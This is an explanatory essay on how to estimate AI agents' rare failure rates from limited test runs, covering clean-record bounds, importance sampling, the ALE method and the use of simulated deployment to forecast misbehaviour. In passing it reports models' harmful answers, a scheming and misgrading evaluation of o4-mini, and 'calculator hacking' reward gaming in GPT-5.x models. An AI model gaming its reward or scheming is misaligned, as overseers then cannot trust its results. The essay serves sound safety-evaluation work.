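DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks, and about half of the variance in its results was between tasks. One success therefore raises its expected chance of solving that task from 34% to 67%, and one failure lowers it to 17%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, and its expected chance is about 91% after a success and 16% after a failure. A tester can't estimate $\rho$, the share of variance between tasks, from a single pass over the benchmark, so these predictions require earlier repeated runs of the same agent or a similar one.

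A single pass over a large benchmark also predicts the average on similar tasks fairly well. For DeepSWE-preview, the standard error over 500 tasks was about 2 percentage points. Predicting results on other kinds of task is harder. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses older models' scores to predict a new model's results on benchmarks it hasn't been run on. For eight models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median errors were 6 to 12 points when one of the new model's scores was known, and 0.5 to 3.7 points when ten were known.

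For another network trained in the same way, the tested network's score is the best available guess, but it gives no idea of how far off the guess might be. Even a few networks leave a lot of uncertainty. If scores follow a bell curve, and $S$ networks have an average of $\bar x$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% range for the next network is

$$\bar x \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1S}$$

where $t$ comes from standard tables and is larger for small samples. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the range is ±50 points after three networks, ±30 after five and ±24 after ten. None of this matters to someone who will deploy exactly the network they tested, but it matters a great deal to a developer who plans to retrain it.

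One run gives the least information about rare failures.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

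The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%. A tester needs about 300 clean runs to rule out rates above 1%. If one of the 300 runs fails, the tester can rule out only rates above about 1.6%.

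Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, never misgraded in 2,800 runs. That is a much better record than most agents have, but the upper bound on its misgrading rate is still about 0.11%. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce more than 1,000 failures.

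Angell and colleagues show that testing a model with one answer per request can miss most of the requests it sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five language models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with greedy decoding, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

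The $3/n$ rule also requires independent runs. Three hundred runs on the same afternoon may share a server configuration that prevents the failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a shared cause changes the risk. Suppose a dangerous task has two steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing both with one attempt at each is one in 10,000. If a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed or every attempt fail, the chance is 1%. Tests of each step from a fresh start would show a 1% success rate in both cases.

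The same test results can also support very different conclusions about an agent that keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a test by Phuong and colleagues, in which an agent failed ten times at each of four steps of a task. They calculated how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result was 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it kept its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step when it gets there by itself than when it starts from the tester's prepared state.

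### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A deployment can be so large that no practical number of ordinary runs is enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. Measuring a failure rate directly takes more runs than setting an upper bound on it. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

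Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of an answer $x$ under the original and altered models, the estimated rate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat P = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

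where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of them is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

However, the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues tested this kind of reweighting on programming tasks where they already knew the failure rate from direct counts. On one task, both versions of the method gave estimates more than 60 times too low, because the altered models never wrote the faulty programs that the original occasionally wrote.

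The ALE method estimates how often a safety-trained model fails, using the change that safety training made to its token probabilities. It reverses this change and continues past the model as it was before safety training until failures become common, then extrapolates back to the safety-trained model. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison took. Two thousand ordinary runs typically produced no failures, while 1,024 runs of the model altered this way produced 124. Over 41 cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. One of the other four estimates was about eight times too low. ALE needs the model's token probabilities at two stages of training, so an outside tester usually can't use it on a commercial model.

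In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over prompts instead. They estimate each test prompt's probability $p$ of producing a bad output and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, and they extend this line to rarer prompts. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

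Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They made each forecast by fitting a line to only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can skew it. They also assumed that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, which is a big assumption if some users are looking for a prompt that works.

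These methods are much better than treating a clean record as a failure rate of zero, but the evidence for them comes mainly from single answers and short programs. Importance sampling may be hard to extend to long agent runs because it multiplies a probability ratio for every token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 10. Typical weights then differ by factors of tens of thousands, and a few runs dominate the estimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also notes that inducing failures can be dangerous if the agent has access to real systems.

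Finding realistic examples of a rare failure is difficult too. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for training a model to produce such examples. No method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of sampling until real examples appeared and fine-tuning on those. That baseline doesn't work when a failure is so rare that the tester can't collect any examples.

### What to vary in further tests

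A tester who can afford more runs has several options, which measure different kinds of variation.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same start with new random draws | How often the agent succeeds from that start | Other starts, tasks and networks |
| Displace the start slightly | Growing differences and nearby basins | Situations far from the tested ones |
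| Vary the prompts, tools and setup | Dependence on wording and software | Variations the tester didn't think of |
| Train further networks | Variation between training seeds | Situations missing from the test |
| Report the spread of results | How much the measured results vary | Variation the tester didn't sample |

If the tester can draw starting positions and prompts at random from those expected in deployment, running each one once is usually best. If 300 runs from 300 random starts all succeed, the failure rate over all such starts is probably no more than about 1%. If all 300 runs use the same start, that limit applies only to that start. Repeats become more useful after a failure, because they help show whether the agent always fails from that start or failed by chance.

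Displacements should be about as large as the differences the agent will meet, or a few millimetres for the delivery robot. Young and Pugeault argue that in real control systems the worst case often matters more than the average. A report on displaced runs should therefore include the standard deviation, the lowest scores and the starts that produced those scores.

Rewording prompts takes little effort and can reveal large effects, as Angell and colleagues found. But the worst result from 25 rewordings doesn't show the average risk to users. To estimate that, the tester needs to know how often people use each wording.

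More runs reduce only the random part of the error. If a test has a bias $b$, meaning the difference between the agent's true success rate in the test and in deployment, the typical squared error after $n$ independent runs is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose a robot succeeds on 98% of dry floors but only 80% of the floors in the warehouse, some of which are wet. After 100 test runs on dry floors, the random error is about 1.4 points, and after 10,000 it is 0.14. The 18-point bias doesn't change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

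Making the test more like deployment reduces bias. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of each type of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. When a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. The researchers also compared it with a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. On the types of misbehaviour both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older prompts 54%.

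However, for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error concerned calculator hacking, a way of gaming the reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.
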